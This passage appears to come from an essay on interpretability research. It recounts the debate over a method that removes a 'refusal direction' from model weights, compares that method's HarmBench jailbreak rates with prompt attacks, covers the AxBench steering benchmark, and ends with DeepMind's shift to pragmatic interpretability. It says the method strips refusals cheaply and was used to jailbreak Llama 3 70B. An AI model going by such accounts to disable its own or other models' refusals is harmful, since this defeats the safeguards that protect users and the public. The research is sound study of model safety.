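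Nanda asked whether matching the best jailbreaks on HarmBench would change the critic's mind. The critic said that beating them under the same assumptions would. The critic added that a method needing far more compute than its rivals would be less impressive, having momentarily confused this one with sparse autoencoders, which take a lot of compute to train. The critic also wanted the team to test the closest simpler technique as a control, to show whether the interpretability was contributing anything.

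Another commenter doubted that anyone whose goal was to remove refusals would choose this method over carefully tuned fine-tuning. Nanda replied that even a new technique slightly worse than fine-tuning would be a partial victory and a clear advance on earlier interpretability work. He accepted that others might reasonably set a higher standard.

The June paper included the HarmBench comparison. Some of the rival attacks apply one addition to every request, and others search for a new wording each time. The table shows the percentage of requests with which each model complied, using its default system prompt:

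| Model | Direction removed | Best attack that applies to all requests | Best attack tailored to each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6 | 20.0 | 34.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9 | 13.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4 | 15.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 73.3 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 75.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 42.2 | 54.5 |

Removing the direction worked very well in Qwen, though not all the rival attacks have results for the 72B model. It worked badly in the two larger Llama 2 models. It scored higher without the system prompt, but those scores are not comparable with the rival attacks' scores, because the rival attacks were all tested with it.

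The comparison also fails the critic's condition of equal assumptions. All six rival methods change the prompt, whereas this one edits the model's weights, and someone who can do that can also fine-tune the model. Arditi and colleagues point out that, unlike fine-tuning, their method needs no examples of harmful answers and no gradient-based training, and that it costs less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

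Nanda later cited actual use as evidence instead. Simon Lermen, who had co-written research on removing safeguards by fine-tuning, chose the new method to jailbreak Llama 3 70B, with some help from Arditi. The method's popularity on Hugging Face also persuaded Nanda that it beat the baselines "on some metric". But many of the modified models there may have had some further training to repair the damage, so they don't reliably test the original technique by itself.

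The critic was right about usefulness, because that depends on the alternatives. But the paper's main claim was that a direction controlling refusal exists, and a better jailbreak would not refute that. The weak points of this claim are the unmatched data and the uncertainty about what the direction represents.

Conferences have not favoured either side's standards. ICML published the study by Zheng and colleagues, NeurIPS accepted the refusal paper, and CAA won its awards despite an untuned baseline. Arditi and colleagues thank the anonymous reviewers for feedback that improved the refusal paper.

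### A common test for steering

By 2025, researchers had many steering methods but no standard way to compare them with prompting and fine-tuning. Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford built one, *AxBench* (2025). They tested whether each method could make two Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model, with 144 training examples per concept.

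For every concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer separate marks of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, which gives low marks heavy weight. Marks of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a single zero makes the score zero. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and calculated the score on the other half, which avoids the bias in CAA's choice of layer.

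A separate test measured how well each method could detect a concept in text, including text that used a related word in another sense. The table shows averages across models and layers:

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, efficient fine-tuning | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA, efficient fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
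| ReFT-r1, a trained direction | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Method from *Representation Engineering* | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts only | – | 0.914 |

The difference of means, which CAA and the refusal paper both rely on, was the best detector, but at steering it scored barely a quarter as high as prompting. The gap was wider in the 9B model than in the 2B model because prompting's score rose from about 0.7 to 1.07, while the difference of means score hardly changed.

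Linear probes were excellent detectors but almost useless for steering. Marks and Tegmark had found a similar difference with truth directions. The word-count classifier is a good control for the detection results because it used no information from inside the model. It still scored 0.914, so much of what the probes detected was visible in the choice of words.

The benchmark does not directly test the best-known alignment results. Making a model mention a bridge is different from making it less sycophantic, and the comparison omitted ablation, the refusal paper's main method. Wu and colleagues may also have disadvantaged the method from *Representation Engineering* by pairing examples at random, whereas Zou and colleagues had paired harmful instructions with harmless ones. Full fine-tuning covered only 20 concepts in the smaller model.

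The benchmark applied an academic standard to both communities' methods, and both contributed to it. Open Philanthropy funded part of the work, and the Stanford team thanked Nanda for advice on choosing features from the sparse autoencoders.

A later study shows that a fair comparison also requires tuning the tested method well. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and name the autoencoder's features, and came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. They present this as a partial rebuttal. But LoRA scored well below prompting in the original study, so most of the practical case for prompting remains.

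### Pragmatic interpretability

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a task on which it can measure progress, and tries simple methods such as prompting before complicated ones. This standard is close to the one the critic applied to the refusal post. Nanda does not think the refusal paper influenced the change much, although the paper's success fits the new approach.

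Turner and Kurzeja had already applied the same test at Google DeepMind when they gave up steering Gemini. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes wider problems with mapping a model's features. Different teams got different results from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could respond to any vaguely religious text, or to apparently unrelated text. In practical work, including lie detection, such maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

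The two communities therefore agree more than they did in 2023 that a new method should have to beat a good prompt. But this standard only works for tasks that can be scored reliably. Researchers can count refusals and mentions of a bridge, but they still lack reliable examples of strategic deception.
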